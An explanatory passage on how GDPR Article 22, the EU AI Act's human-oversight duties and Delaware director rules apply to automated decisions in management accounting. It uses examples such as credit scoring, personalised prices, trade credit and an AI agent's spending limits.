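Delaware's rules govern how directors make decisions. European law sometimes gives people a say in decisions that affect them, but it applies to few of the decisions in management accounting.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is an online lender automatically refusing a loan application.

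Companies can still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where companies rely on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the result. This resembles exception review, but the person, not the system, flags the case.

A token human approval does not avoid the EU rule on automated decisions. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In 2025 the court held that an Austrian customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit check had used their data. A phone company had refused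 the customer a contract costing €10 a month after the check.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

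Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and use, so reviewing exceptions or monitoring the system may be enough. The article normally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features.

These duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). A lender that uses a credit model in the meantime still has to comply with the GDPR.

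| Decision made by a model | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| One lamp price for all customers | No | No |
| A price based on one shopper's data | Only if the effect is serious enough | Usually no |
| A consumer's loan application | Yes, if fully automated | Yes |
| One person's life or health insurance premium | Probably, if fully automated | Yes |
| Trade credit for a limited company | No | No |
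| Trade credit for a self-employed carpenter | Probably, if fully automated | Probably |
| A stock order, product cost or factory | No | No |

A personalised price comes under Article 22 only if it affects the shopper significantly. The data protection authorities give the example of a price so high that it effectively prevents someone from buying. Charging one shopper $70 for a lamp and another $67 would be unlikely to qualify, though other privacy and consumer rules may apply.

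When a supplier uses the same model to set a $5,000 trade credit limit for a limited company and for a self-employed carpenter, only the carpenter's limit is a decision about an individual. The supplier could sort customers by legal form and let only individuals such as the carpenter ask for human review, or it could offer review to everyone, which would be simpler and might also catch errors about small companies.

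Most internal decisions fall outside both laws because they concern things and money. An order for 120 chairs affects nobody's legal rights, and a model that forecasts the factory's sales is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Closing the factory could put 200 people out of work, but a forecast of chair sales does not assess any of them. But a cost-cutting model that ranks employees by performance and recommends whom to dismiss is high-risk under the AI Act, and Article 22 also applies if nobody meaningfully reviews the result.

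If the factory needs the board's approval, company law requires people to vote on it, because only people can be directors of a Delaware company. For smaller investments, the board can authorise the CFO to approve machines costing up to $200,000, and the CFO might let an AI agent approve those below $20,000. Neither EU law nor Delaware's rule on who can be a director requires a person to review each of those purchases. The directors still have to decide how much the agent may spend in a year, since 500 machines at $19,000 each would cost $9.5 million, nearly half the price of the factory.
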